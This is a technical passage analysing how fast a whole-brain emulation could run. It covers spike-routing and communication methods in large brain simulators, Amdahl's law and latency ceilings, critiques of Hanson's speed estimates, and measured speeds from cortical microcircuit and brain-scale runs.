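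Several programs try to limit communication between processors while balancing their load. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm for the Digital Twin Brain that places neurons with many connections between them on the same GPU, while keeping the total load on each GPU about equal. In a test with 10 billion neurons on 2,000 GPUs, the busiest GPU sent 31.2% less data than with random placement. For the full model of 86 billion neurons, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that the heaviest traffic fell by up to about 50% compared with filling the GPUs one after another.

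Placing neurons well cannot remove the traffic between processors that the brain's long-range wiring creates. Lu, Zeng and colleagues compared their brain model with an artificial network with the same number of neurons and synapses, but in which each voxel connected to only two neighbours. The artificial network ran considerably faster.

### Forwarding spikes in bundles

A neuron's thousands of targets can be spread across thousands of processors. CerebroSim ran 294,912 processes, 16 on each of 18,432 nodes, and each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message was 357 bytes. According to Feng and colleagues, network links approach full speed with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small would use less than a twentieth of the available bandwidth.

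One solution is to send some messages through intermediate processors, so that each processor needs fewer direct connections. The Digital Twin Brain does this with two-level routing. Du and colleagues grouped together GPUs that exchange a lot of data. GPUs in the same group send spikes directly to one another. A spike for another group goes to a bridge GPU in the sender's own group, which passes it on. In the test with 2,000 GPUs, this reduced the average number of connections per GPU from 1,552 to 88.

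The result of 88 connections per GPU is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If 2,000 GPUs form about 45 groups of about 45, each GPU needs about 44 connections within its group and one to each of the 44 other groups. The total grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, so a machine four times as large needs about twice as many connections per GPU. The same test took more than four and a half hours with random placement and direct connections, but less than 0.4 seconds with the new methods. Such a large gap suggests that the original network was too congested to work at all.

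CerebroSim uses a similar method with more stages. It arranges the processes in a virtual grid, which exists only in the software and need not match the physical cables. The version that worked best uses a three-dimensional grid, in which a process exchanges messages directly only with those that share two of its three coordinates. Messages to any other process take two or three hops. For example, in a grid of 64 by 64 by 72, which has room for all 294,912 processes, each process would have only 197 direct partners.

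At each hop, the program combines all the spikes with the same next stop into one packet. The receiving process unpacks it, keeps the spikes meant for its own neurons, and regroups the rest for the next hop. Going from two dimensions to three or four adds hops but gives each process fewer partners, so more spikes can be combined in each packet. In tests on up to 2,304 nodes, the three-dimensional grids performed 10% to 94% better than the alternatives.

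Forwarding also avoids sending spikes to processes that don't need them. Feng and colleagues compared CerebroSim with a version that used a standard MPI operation to send every process the spikes of all the others, so each process had to search through many irrelevant spikes. Replacing this operation with CerebroSim's method improved the performance of the whole simulation by 59% to 262%.

### Sending spikes early

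Processors can also compute while messages are on their way. In the Digital Twin Brain, a GPU updates its neurons, hands over their spikes for sending, and then works out the inputs from neurons on the same GPU before it has to wait for spikes from elsewhere. Exchanges are 1 millisecond of brain time apart, and every spike is due at the next exchange because Lu and colleagues left synaptic delays out of the model.

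CerebroSim uses the delays to send some spikes early. It keeps a queue of outgoing spikes for each coming step and first sends those that must leave in the current step, at full speed. If the network has spare capacity, it then starts sending spikes that are not due until later steps. It tracks the number of unfinished packets and stops the early sending when there are too many, so that these spikes do not hold up urgent ones. A spike that arrives early waits in the receiver's memory until its proper step, so the result of the simulation stays the same.

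Because the average delay is 75.7 steps, most spikes can travel while the processors are computing. Processors have to wait only for spikes with very short delays. This works as long as each step contains enough computation to cover the sending time. When Feng and colleagues spread a model of half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, each node had too little computation to do this, and communication began to add to the run time.

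### Continuing without waiting

Another program from the same university, *OACM* (Optimistic Asynchronous Communication Model), lets processes continue before all the spikes have arrived, as if nothing important were missing, and goes back to correct any mistakes. This approach is known in computing as "optimistic". Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built the program on the CORTEX simulator.

OACM's processes wait for one another only once every 20 steps, or 2 milliseconds of brain time. In between, each uses whatever spikes have reached it. If a process has already computed step 15 when it receives a spike that should have affected one of its neurons at step 12, it restores that neuron to its state at step 11, adds the missing input and recomputes the steps since then for that neuron alone.

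The correction may change whether the neuron fired. If it should have fired but did not, the process sends out the missing spike. If it fired when it should not have, the process sends an "anti-spike", which subtracts the earlier spike's effect from each target. Either message may also arrive late and cause further corrections, but these cannot go back beyond a limit that the processes set each time they synchronise.

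Spikes need to arrive quickly because each late one causes extra work. OACM therefore writes spikes straight into the receiving process's memory without checking whether that process is ready. It arranges the processes in a two-dimensional grid, where any message needs at most two hops. It also divides each brain area into parts according to the expected workload and gives each part its own process. This keeps most traffic local without putting a large area on a single processor.

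Feng, Zeng and colleagues tested OACM on a model of marmoset cortex with 9.7 million neurons in 116 areas. At best it ran 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX, mainly because it spent less time synchronising. Extending the window beyond 20 steps did not make it faster, since the number of corrections kept rising. The speedup also depends on how the neurons are connected. On the cortical microcircuit model, where neurons on every processor connect to neurons on every other, OACM was slightly slower than CORTEX on one node and only 1.1 times as fast on two. With more nodes, late messages and corrections increased.

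An emulation would be harder to correct in this way. OACM saves each neuron's recent voltages, inputs and refractory states, which take up little memory compared with the synapses. If the synapses could learn, a late spike might also have changed their weights, and the program would have to save and restore the weights too. The largest test used 174 nodes, about a hundredth as many as CerebroSim, so it is unclear how often corrections would be needed at human scale.

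### Keeping threads from overwriting each other

Once the spikes have arrived, the threads within a process share the work of delivering them, and they can interfere with one another in what programmers call a race condition. Suppose a neuron's input is 5 and two spikes should add 2 and 3. If two threads read the 5 at the same moment, one writes back 7 and the other 8. The total should be 10, but whichever thread writes last erases the other's contribution.

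The usual remedy is either a lock, which makes one thread wait while another changes a value, or a special processor instruction that completes the addition without interruption. Both take time, and a brain simulation would need one or the other for an enormous number of small additions, even though collisions are rare.

CerebroSim prevents two threads from writing to the same neuron by dividing the receiving neurons among the threads in advance. Every thread reads the full list of incoming spikes but handles only the synapses that lead to its own neurons. This repeated reading takes less time than using locks would.

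Most of the remaining delivery time goes into fetching synapses from memory, because each one needs very little arithmetic. CerebroSim keeps the synapses and their index in the node's fast memory and requests the next synapse while working on the current one.

### Regenerating synapses

CerebroSim can also avoid storing most of its synapses. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so a program that used the series to choose a neuron's targets can discard the list of targets and produce it again whenever the neuron fires.

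Izhikevich's 2005 simulation already regenerated its wiring, and *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) describes a similar method that stores only the network's parameters. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) describes a simple case, in which a neuron connects to every other neuron with the same small probability. The program randomly draws the distance to the next actual target and skips the neurons in between, instead of drawing a random number for each possible target.

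CerebroSim's wiring is more elaborate but still follows statistical rules. Brain scans supply the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to those in another, and the program draws weights and delays from bell-shaped distributions. When a neuron fires, each receiving process computes a seed from the neuron's number and several other values, uses it to regenerate the targets, weights and delays, and delivers the spike. Regenerating the connections adds little to the running time because LineShine's processors can generate random numbers very quickly.

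Feng and colleagues measured the saving on 144 nodes, with a model of just under 1% of the brain's regions. They first shrank the index, which normally has an entry for every neuron in the model, although most neurons have no targets on a given process. Removing the empty entries reduced memory use to 65.0% of the original, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8%.

### Why an emulation has to store its synapses

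An emulation of a particular person could use the smaller index, but it could not regenerate its synapses, because no short rule reproduces the connections of a scanned brain.

Searching for a seed that happens to generate the right connections would not save any storage either, because the seed would have to be as long as the compressed list of connections. If a neuron has 1,000 targets among 86 billion neurons, and every set of 1,000 is equally likely, specifying the right set takes about 28 bits per synapse. Real neurons connect more often to nearby neurons, which lowers the figure somewhat, but the program would still have to store each neuron's particular targets and the strength of each synapse.

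Learning rules out regeneration even if the brain's original wiring came from a seed. If a synapse grows stronger with use, the generator will still return its old strength the next time the neuron fires, and the emulation will lose what it learned. Feng and colleagues restrict the method to synapses that never change. They leave learning out of their model entirely, citing a lack of biological evidence on how to set the learning parameters across the whole brain.

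Programs that allow for learning keep each synapse in memory. NEST can simulate learning because it stores every connection explicitly and at high numerical precision, according to Kurth and colleagues, although they did not use learning in their speed tests. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) describes a method for adding and removing synapses during a simulation, with weak ones more likely to be removed. The method works on stored tables on a single GPU. Golosio and colleagues leave adding and removing synapses across many GPUs to future work. They also leave efficient ways to load a complete connectome from a file, which an emulation would have to do before it could start.

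Accounts differ on whether the Digital Twin Brain stores data for each synapse. Lu, Zeng and colleagues describe tables that list the source, type and weight of every synapse, while Golosio and colleagues write that the program does not store information about individual synapses. The cluster had 224 terabytes of GPU memory for 47.8 trillion synapses, or less than five bytes each, which leaves little room for full tables. In either case the wiring is statistical, like CerebroSim's.

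An emulation could use all of CerebroSim's methods for forwarding spikes, sending them early and separating threads, because these methods do not depend on how CerebroSim obtains its synapses. But if the proportions from the 144-node test hold for a whole brain, storing the synapses would take about three times as much memory as regenerating them.

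## Why adding processors stops helping

Adding processors reduces the time spent computing but not the time spent sending spikes between processors. Eventually the processors spend most of their time waiting for spikes, and adding more hardly speeds up the emulation.

### The time for one exchange interval

Let *d* be the amount of brain time the processors compute between two exchanges of spikes. It can be no longer than the minimum delay. The clock time for one round of computing and exchanging is about

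T = W / (P × r) + L + S

W is the number of operations the whole brain needs for the interval, P is the number of processors and r is the number of operations each carries out per second. L is the latency of the exchange, and S is the time lost waiting for the slowest processor. Since each round covers *d* of brain time, the speed factor is *d*/T.

Adding processors shrinks only the first term. For example, at the 2025 estimate of 10¹⁹ operations per second of brain time, an interval of 1 millisecond takes 10¹⁶ operations. If each node delivers 10¹⁴ operations per second, a little below the peak of a LineShine node, a single node needs 100 seconds to compute the interval. This example also assumes that latency and waiting together add 10 microseconds to every round.

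| Nodes | Computing time per interval | Latency and waiting | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 µs | 10 µs | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 µs | 10 µs | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 100 µs | 10 µs | 9.1 |
| 10 million | 10 µs | 10 µs | 50 |
| 100 million | 1 µs | 10 µs | 91 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 µs | 10 µs | 99 |

Up to a million nodes, each tenfold increase in nodes gives about nine or ten times the speed. The next tenfold increase gives only 5.5 times the speed, and the one after that 1.8 times. The speed never reaches 100 times real time, because even if computing took no time, each millisecond of brain time would still take 10 microseconds.

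No computer has close to a million such nodes (LineShine has 22,680), but a simpler brain model would reach the flat part of the curve with far fewer. With point neurons, and synapses updated only when spikes arrive, a second of brain time takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The arithmetic for a speed of 50 would then need about 4,400 nodes instead of 10 million, although memory and network bandwidth would limit such a machine before arithmetic did. The ceiling would still be 100, since it does not depend on W. Extra biological detail therefore increases the number of nodes needed for any given speed without lowering the ceiling, unless it also forces the processors to exchange data more often.

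CerebroSim has already begun to gain less speed from each added node. When Feng and colleagues spread a simulation of half a brain over eight times as many nodes, it ran about 5.7 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

The flattening follows a general rule known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Suppose a fraction *s* of a program's running time on one processor goes into work that cannot be divided. With P processors, the program runs faster by a factor of

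speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

The speedup stays below 1/*s* however large P becomes. If 1% of the work cannot be split among processors, adding more of them can never make the program more than 100 times as fast.

In the example above, the indivisible part takes 10 microseconds out of 100 seconds, or one part in ten million, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup to ten million. A single node, if it had enough memory, would run the brain at 0.00001 times human speed, so adding processors could raise the speed to at most 100 times human speed.

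In *Constructive community race*, a review of simulations of the cortical microcircuit model, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing speed with speedup. Speedup is how many times faster a program runs in parallel than on one processor. Speed is how fast the simulation runs relative to the living brain, so a simulation with an enormous speedup can still be slower than the brain.

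In a brain simulation, the indivisible part can grow as processors are added, whereas Amdahl's law assumes it stays the same size. Suppose every node exchanges messages with every other node, and handling each partner takes 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). At 100,000 nodes, handling the partners takes a millisecond, as long as the computing does, and the speed is only about 0.5. At a million nodes the speed falls to 0.1, so the larger machine is slower. Forwarding spikes through a grid avoids most of this slowdown. In a grid of 100 by 100 by 100, each of the million nodes has 297 direct partners, which add only 3 microseconds, and the speed stays close to 9 even if two more hops add a couple of microseconds.

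Waiting for the slowest processor also takes longer in a larger machine. If finishing times follow a bell curve, the slowest of a thousand processors typically finishes 3.2 standard deviations later than the average, and the slowest of a million finishes 4.9 later. With a standard deviation of 1 microsecond, the wait rises from about 3 microseconds to about 5.

The standard deviation will probably not shrink in proportion to each processor's share of the work, because an interruption by the operating system takes the same time however few neurons the processor has, and spike traffic is uneven. The largest message in Feng and colleagues' whole-brain run was 53,320 bytes, about 150 times the average. One of a LineShine node's eight network interfaces would take about 2 microseconds to send it, twice the network's latency.

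### The latency ceiling

With unlimited processors, the computing time drops out of the formula, leaving

speed factor ≤ minimum delay ÷ time per exchange

Senk and colleagues give a latency of 5 microseconds for an older version of InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers, and 0.5 microseconds for a modern one. LineShine's latency is 1.07 microseconds. The table shows the highest possible speed factor for each latency, assuming the exchange takes only as long as the messages take to travel.

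| Latency per hop | 0.1 ms delay, one hop | 0.1 ms delay, three hops | 1 ms delay, one hop | 1 ms delay, three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µs | 20 | 7 | 200 | 67 |
| 1 µs | 100 | 33 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 0.5 µs | 200 | 67 | 2,000 | 667 |

The three-hop columns are closer to what a large machine would need. CerebroSim's best grid takes up to three hops, and regrouping the spikes at each hop adds time. On a network like LineShine's, an emulation with delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds would therefore have a ceiling of tens of times real time, and one whose shortest delay was 1 millisecond, hundreds of times.

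Sending spikes while the processors compute brings an emulation closer to its speed ceiling, because communication time overlaps with computing time. It does not raise the ceiling, which depends on the shortest spike delay, not the average. A spike due in 0.1 milliseconds of brain time still has to arrive before the receiving neuron needs it.

One way to raise the ceiling is to keep neurons with short delays between them on the same node, as Lober and colleagues did with the areas of monkey cortex. But adding nodes for speed makes this harder. With a million nodes, each would hold about 86,000 neurons, roughly the number under one square millimetre of cortex. The boundaries between nodes would then cut through cortical areas and separate neurons that are close neighbours.

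The programmer could also round short delays up to a full millisecond. That would raise the ceiling tenfold, but spikes would arrive up to 0.9 milliseconds late, and nobody knows whether a faithful emulation could tolerate that. Gap junctions, which have no delay, would make the problem worse because the processors at either end would have to exchange voltages at least once per time step.

### A limit inside the GPU

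Graphics processors (GPUs) have a further delay unrelated to the network. A GPU program consists of small routines called kernels, which the main processor launches one after another. Each kernel starts only after all the GPU's cores have finished the previous one, so no core delivers spikes before the neurons that fired them have been updated.

Launching a kernel, a program that runs on a GPU, takes a fixed time, and Senk and colleagues cite a measured minimum of 2.5 microseconds. GeNN, a simulator for GPUs, launches four kernels per time step when it runs the cortical microcircuit model. The launches therefore take at least 10 microseconds for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, which limits the speed to about 10 times real time. Adding GPUs would not raise this limit, since each would need its own four launches at every step. If the GPUs also had to exchange spikes over a network with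 a latency of 5 microseconds, the limit would fall to about 7 times real time.

Merging the four kernels into one would raise this limit to about 40, provided the programmer found another way to synchronize the cores.

### What speed costs near the ceiling

Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap speed". With fixed latency and waiting times, the formula for T gives the number of nodes an operator needs for any speed:

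nodes = nodes for real time × speed factor ÷ (1 − speed factor/ceiling)

Here "nodes for real time" means the number needed for the computing alone, which is 100,000 in the example. An emulation running at a tenth of the ceiling speed needs 11% more nodes than it would if speed rose in proportion to the number of nodes. It needs twice as many at half the ceiling and ten times as many at nine-tenths.

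Speed therefore gets expensive gradually, with no sharp cutoff. An operator willing to pay 11% more than if cost rose in proportion to speed can go up to a tenth of the ceiling, and one willing to pay twice the proportional cost can go up to half. For a ceiling of 100, the highest speed that still counts as cheap is somewhere between 10 and 50.

### Hanson's million-fold estimate

Hanson's own figure is far higher, at least a million times human speed. *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, bases that figure on separate comparisons of how fast signals travel and how fast neurons react.

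Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on electronic circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second, about one million to 300 million times faster. Hanson argues that if signal delays limit speed, this ratio gives the greatest possible speed for an emulation the size of a brain, and that a smaller machine could be proportionally faster.

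The second comparison starts from a neuron's reaction time, which Hanson puts at 20 milliseconds or more. The fastest electronic circuits can switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, some ten billion times faster. If a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 of these switching cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make such fast circuits worth using. Otherwise, the top cheap speed could be lower.

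Ten thousand cycles is a reasonable allowance for a simple neuron. In 20 milliseconds, a point neuron goes through 200 time steps of four operations each. It also receives about 23 spikes if each of its inputs fires once a second, and each spike takes ten operations, so the total is roughly 1,000 operations. A five-compartment neuron takes 600 operations per step, or 120,000 in total, so it would fit within the allowance only if a dozen or more circuits shared the work.

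Both cases assume that every neuron has at least one circuit to itself, and that the circuit runs at the fastest switching speed ever measured. A processor's clock cycle is much longer than the time one transistor takes to switch, because each cycle must fit many switches in sequence. At 3 gigahertz, a common clock rate, 10,000 cycles take 3.3 microseconds, which reduces the estimate from a million to about 6,000. A core that computes several hundred neurons in turn, as in the CPU simulations that Senk and colleagues review, would reduce it to around 10. Raising the clock rate instead would use disproportionately more energy.

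#### The size of the machine

The comparison of signal speeds assumes that the emulation is about as large as a brain, but the first one will probably fill a hall. If the longest cable run is 100 metres, the machine is nearly 700 times as long as a 15-centimetre brain, so signals that travel a million times faster than nerve signals would cross it less than 2,000 times as quickly as nerve signals cross a brain. That figure applies to the fastest nerve fibres, which set the tightest limit, and it assumes that the neurons are laid out in the hall as they are in the head. If two neurons with a 0.1-millisecond delay between them were placed at opposite ends of the hall, the cable alone would limit the emulation's speed to 150 times that of a brain.

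These limits count only the time a signal spends in the cable. At half the speed of light, a signal covers 100 metres in 0.67 microseconds, but a real message also has to pass through network cards and switches. For a first-generation emulation, cable length and the delay in this hardware matter about equally.

#### Access to memory

Hanson's estimate also leaves out the time it takes to fetch data. Ordinary main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds to return a value. At a million times human speed, a time step of 0.1 milliseconds would last 0.1 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the time needed to fetch one value. Even one memory access per step would limit the emulation to about 1,000 times human speed.

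Delivering a spike takes at least two memory accesses, first to the index and then to the synapses. A program can have many requests under way at once, which increases the number of spikes it delivers per second, but each spike must still wait for both accesses in turn. If each access takes 100 nanoseconds, spikes with a 0.1-millisecond delay would limit the emulation to 500 times real time, even without counting network time.

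Memory bandwidth is a different kind of limit, because it grows with the number of nodes. A LineShine node can read its 64 gigabytes of fast memory in about 8 milliseconds. If synapses fill that memory and each receives one spike per second, the program has to read all of it once per second of brain time, so it could run at up to 125 times real time. With twice as many nodes, each node would hold half as many synapses and could read them in half the time.

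Running an emulation a million times faster than a living brain would require memory right next to the circuits that use it. The BrainScaleS system comes close to this arrangement, with a separate analogue circuit for each neuron on a chip the size of a silicon wafer. Senk and colleagues give its speed as 10,000 times that of a living brain, but so far only a reduced version of the cortical microcircuit fits on a wafer. At fewer than 80,000 neurons per wafer, a human brain would need more than a million wafers. They would fill a very large building, and the messages between them would again limit the speed.

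Hanson's estimate is best treated as an upper limit for compact, purpose-built hardware that does not yet exist. The ceilings in the tens or hundreds are a better guide for an emulation spread across a hall of ordinary nodes.

### Splitting one brain over a million machines

Readers of Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* (2021), an essay on what would happen to the economy if people could be copied, debated these limits on the forum LessWrong. One reader proposed using the available hardware to run a single emulation very fast instead of many at human speed. A thousand researchers would each have to learn the problem and then coordinate with the others, while one researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would have to learn it only once.

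The proposal relied on a brain having far more neurons than a data centre has processors. A data centre has perhaps 100,000 processors and a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, so the work can be split among many more processors. The reader guessed that a million machines might run an emulation about 500,000 times as fast as one machine. They thought the speedup might even exceed a million times, because each machine would handle less data and could keep it closer to the processor.

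A speedup of 500,000 is a reasonable estimate. The example at the start of this section gives about 900,000 for a million nodes. But a single node in that example runs at 0.00001 times human speed, so a 500,000-fold speedup would make the emulation only five times as fast as a person. The point about data also has some merit. The 1 to 3 petabytes of data for a human brain would fit entirely in the fast memory of about 16,000 to 47,000 LineShine nodes, while a smaller machine would have to keep part of it in slower memory.

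#### The objection from Amdahl's law

A critic replied that communication between neurons is a serial bottleneck. Giving each of GPT-3's roughly 175 billion parameters its own processor would not make the language model run 175 billion times faster, and a machine with one processor per neuron would likewise spend nearly all its time waiting for signals. The critic also noted that hardware was already becoming very parallel, with systems built from Intel's Loihi chips offering 100 million circuits designed to act as neurons. The reader who had made the proposal then became less sure of it.

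The number of neurons per processor is a poor guide to where the gains end. In the example, latency and waiting take up half the time at 10 million nodes, when each node still has 8,600 neurons to compute. With a faster network, this would happen at a larger number of nodes. The critic was therefore right that communication sets the limit, and didn't need to assume one processor per neuron to show it. But Amdahl's law does not rule out large gains before that limit. In the example, speed rises almost in proportion to the number of nodes up to a million, which is many more than any first-generation emulation is likely to have.

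#### The threefold limit

Another commenter used a small calculation to try to show that the gains would end much sooner. Suppose that running a brain at human speed takes 10 units of computing and 1 unit of data transfer per second, and that each node can supply 10 units of each. One node is then just enough for human speed. Twice human speed takes two nodes, each of which needs all the data in half the time, so the total data transfer rises to 4 units. At three times human speed it is 9 units, and the commenter concluded that more nodes would bring no further benefit.

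The calculation gives each node its own 10 units of capacity, which a node would reach only at a speed of 10. Three nodes would have 30 units between them and need 9. Under these assumptions, the total needed grows with the square of the speed and passes 10 units at a speed of about 3.2, but this is a limit only if all the nodes share one link with a capacity of 10 units.

Even an estimate of 10 times real time is too low, because a node needs only the spikes that affect its own neurons. In the worst case, every spike travels separately to each of its target synapses. If each of 100 trillion synapses receives one spike per second, at 8 bytes per message, that comes to 800 terabytes per second of brain time. A hundred thousand nodes with LineShine's network connections could receive a total of 20,000 terabytes per second, enough for 25 times real time. A million nodes could reach 250 times.

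These figures assume that the network can carry full traffic to every node at once, in packets large enough to use its whole bandwidth. Forwarding spikes over three hops would use up to three times as much bandwidth. Bandwidth can still be the tighter limit for simple models on small machines. For example, 4,400 nodes could do the arithmetic for point neurons at a speed of 50, but in this worst case they could receive only enough spikes for a speed of about 1.

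#### Slow signals and local connections

The proposal's author replied to the objection about data that signals in the brain travel at tens of metres per second and have to pass through the space in between. A computer could therefore divide the brain into small cubes, each communicating only with the six that share a face with it. The commenter who had calculated the threefold limit agreed that this would help a good deal, but noted that a cube's surface shrinks more slowly than its volume, so with smaller cubes each machine has to communicate more per unit of computing.

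This change makes a large difference in the commenter's units. The data each node must transfer rises with the cube root of the number of nodes, so if the traffic through a cube's surface starts at 1 unit, it reaches 10 units only at 1,000 nodes and 1,000 times human speed. Beyond that, the speed keeps rising, but quadrupling it takes eight times as many nodes.

Passing every signal from cube to cube would limit the emulation's speed, however, because each handover takes time. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, so if it were divided into a million cubes, each would be about a millimetre wide. A nerve fibre 10 centimetres long would pass through nearly 100 of them. If each handover took 1 microsecond, a signal would need almost 100 microseconds of clock time to reach the other end. The fastest fibres carry a signal that far in 0.83 milliseconds of brain time, so the emulation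 could run at no more than about 9 times human speed. Sending the signal straight to its target in a single 1-microsecond message would raise that limit to about 800 times human speed.

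## Speeds measured in real simulations

The limits calculated so far are based on formulas and hardware specifications, and real simulations have mostly run much slower than those limits. The clearest measurements come from a small model that many groups have run on different hardware.

### The cortical microcircuit

The cortical microcircuit model has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain, but unlike most larger models, it has a realistic number of synapses per neuron. In ten seconds of brain time, its neurons fire about 2.5 million times, or three times a second each, and cause 9.6 billion synaptic events. When the model appeared in 2014, one second of brain time took several minutes to compute.

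Senk and colleagues collected 14 later measurements, and the table gives nine of them as speed factors. The measurements leave out the time needed to build the network before the simulation starts.

| Year | Hardware | Clock time per second of brain time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 SpiNNaker boards | 20 s | 0.05 |
| 2018 | 12 CPU nodes | 2.5 s | 0.41 |
| 2018 | 1 GPU (Tesla V100) | 1.8 s | 0.54 |
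| 2019 | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 1 s | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 GPU (Titan RTX) | 0.7 s | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 2 CPU nodes | 0.53 s | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 s | 4 |
| 2023 | 1 GPU (RTX 4090) | 0.27 s | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 s | 20 |

In five years, the highest measured speed rose from about half the speed of a living brain to 20 times that speed. Simulations on a single GPU became about seven times faster over the same period, through newer chips and better software. The rest of the gain came from machines built or configured for this kind of work.

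An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic circuits the user can rewire after manufacture, so it can become a custom circuit for one task without the expense of producing a new chip. neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGA boards with dedicated circuits for updating leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, set the 2023 record. It fetches synapses from memory in advance, and direct links between distant boards reduce the number of hops each spike makes. The cluster finishes each 0.1-millisecond step in 5 microseconds, including the exchange of spikes. According to Senk and colleagues, programs on ordinary CPU nodes took longer than that just to communicate.

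The 2022 FPGA machine is less relevant to emulation because it regenerates its synapses from seeds. neuroAIx reads stored synapses, as an emulation would have to, but its 2023 version did not support learning.

SpiNNaker is a chip designed for spiking networks, with 18 small, low-power cores running at 200 megahertz and a router that can send copies of one spike to many cores. A board holds 48 chips. The designers intended it to simulate networks in real time with steps of 1 millisecond, but van Albada and colleagues found in 2018 that the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds for accurate results. They had to run the simulation at a twentieth of human speed because of how SpiNNaker's software assigned the model to the cores.

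A year later the same chip ran the model in real time. Rhodes and colleagues spread the processing of incoming spikes over more cores and improved the synchronisation between them. They also changed the neurons' starting voltages, because too many neurons had been firing in the first step. They used 12 boards instead of 6, so the twentyfold speedup amounts to tenfold per board. A first-generation emulation will also run on new software, and its first working version could easily be several times slower than its hardware allows.

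BrainScaleS, the analogue system that runs 10,000 times faster than biological real time, is missing from the table because the full microcircuit model does not fit on it. One wafer has 43 million synapses, about a seventh of what the model needs. Users also have to join several neuron circuits to give one neuron enough inputs, which leaves fewer neurons.

### What extra nodes added

Two of the studies ran the same program on different numbers of nodes. This tests strong scaling, which is how much faster a model of fixed size runs as processors are added. Van Albada and colleagues reached a speed of 0.22 on 3 nodes and 0.41 on 12, so four times the hardware gave 1.9 times the speed. Their cluster had 32 nodes, but the model ran fastest on 12. Kurth and colleagues later reached 1.5 on one much newer node and 1.9 on two, which is about 1.3 times as fast.

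These pairs also give a rough idea of where the speed would have levelled off. Suppose the clock time for one second of brain time has a part that shrinks in proportion to the number of nodes, *n*, and a part that stays the same:

clock time = *a*/*n* + *b*

The 2018 measurements, 4.58 seconds on 3 nodes and 2.47 on 12, give *a* = 8.5 seconds and *b* = 1.8 seconds. Even with unlimited nodes, the speed could not have exceeded 1/*b*, or about 0.57. The newer pair of measurements gives *b* = 0.39 seconds and a limit of about 2.6. The true limits may be lower, because two measurements are very few for a fit and the fixed part, *b*, can grow as nodes are added.

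Both are well below the latency ceiling, which is 20 times real time for a 0.1-millisecond delay and a latency of 5 microseconds. The fixed part was about 176 microseconds per step in the 2018 runs and 39 in the later ones, so most of it must have come from something other than latency, such as software overhead and waiting for the slowest process. The FPGA cluster ran at 20 times real time, which shows that special hardware and software can remove nearly all of this overhead, but it isn't safe to assume that an early emulation on ordinary nodes would do the same.

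The operator of a human brain emulation would also have much more work to divide among nodes. When the microcircuit ran on two nodes, each handled about 40,000 neurons. At that load, a human brain would fill more than two million nodes, so an operator with a few thousand could still divide the work among many more. But the largest simulations suggest that adding nodes would stop increasing the speed before the number reached two million.

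### Brain-size runs

Speeds fall quickly as models grow. Senk and colleagues say the 32-area model of monkey cortex, which uses an adapted microcircuit for each area, still runs far slower than real time on both CPUs and GPUs. In 2009, IBM researchers ran a cat-scale cortex model with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses on 147,456 processors. At an average firing rate of one spike per second, it ran about 643 times slower than real time, and the slowdown increased in proportion to the firing rate.

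Lu and colleagues' survey also lists a simulation that ran faster than real time. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cat-scale cerebellum with a billion neurons, using 1,280 processors and steps of 1 millisecond. Each second of brain activity took 0.78 seconds to simulate. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has a regular, repeating structure and, in such models, few synapses per neuron. The same number of cortical neurons would cause far more synaptic events and send more spikes over long distances.

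The table compares three very large simulations of point neurons. The earliest, by Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki, modeled layered cortex on Japan's K computer.

| Model | Computer | Time step | Spikes per neuron per second | Clock time per second of brain time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered cortex, 6 billion neurons, 24.5 trillion synapses | 63,504 nodes | 0.1 ms | 4 | 322 s | 0.003 |
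| Digital Twin Brain, 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | 14,012 GPUs in 3,503 nodes | 1 ms | 7 | 65 s | 0.015 |
| The same | The same | 1 ms | 15 | 78.8 s | 0.013 |
| The same | The same | 1 ms | 30 | 118.8 s | 0.008 |
| CerebroSim, 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses | 18,432 nodes | not reported | not reported | not reported | unknown |

#### The Digital Twin Brain

The Digital Twin Brain has the best measured speed for a model with as many neurons as a human brain. At its lowest firing rate, it would take about five and a half hours to simulate a five-minute conversation.

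The clock time rises more slowly than the firing rate. Going from 7 to 30 spikes per second quadruples the number of synaptic events, but the run takes only 1.8 times as long. If the trend between 7 and 15 spikes per second continued down to zero, a run with no spikes would still take about 53 of the 65 seconds. A quieter brain would therefore run only slightly faster, taking about 55 seconds at one spike per second, or a speed of 0.018.

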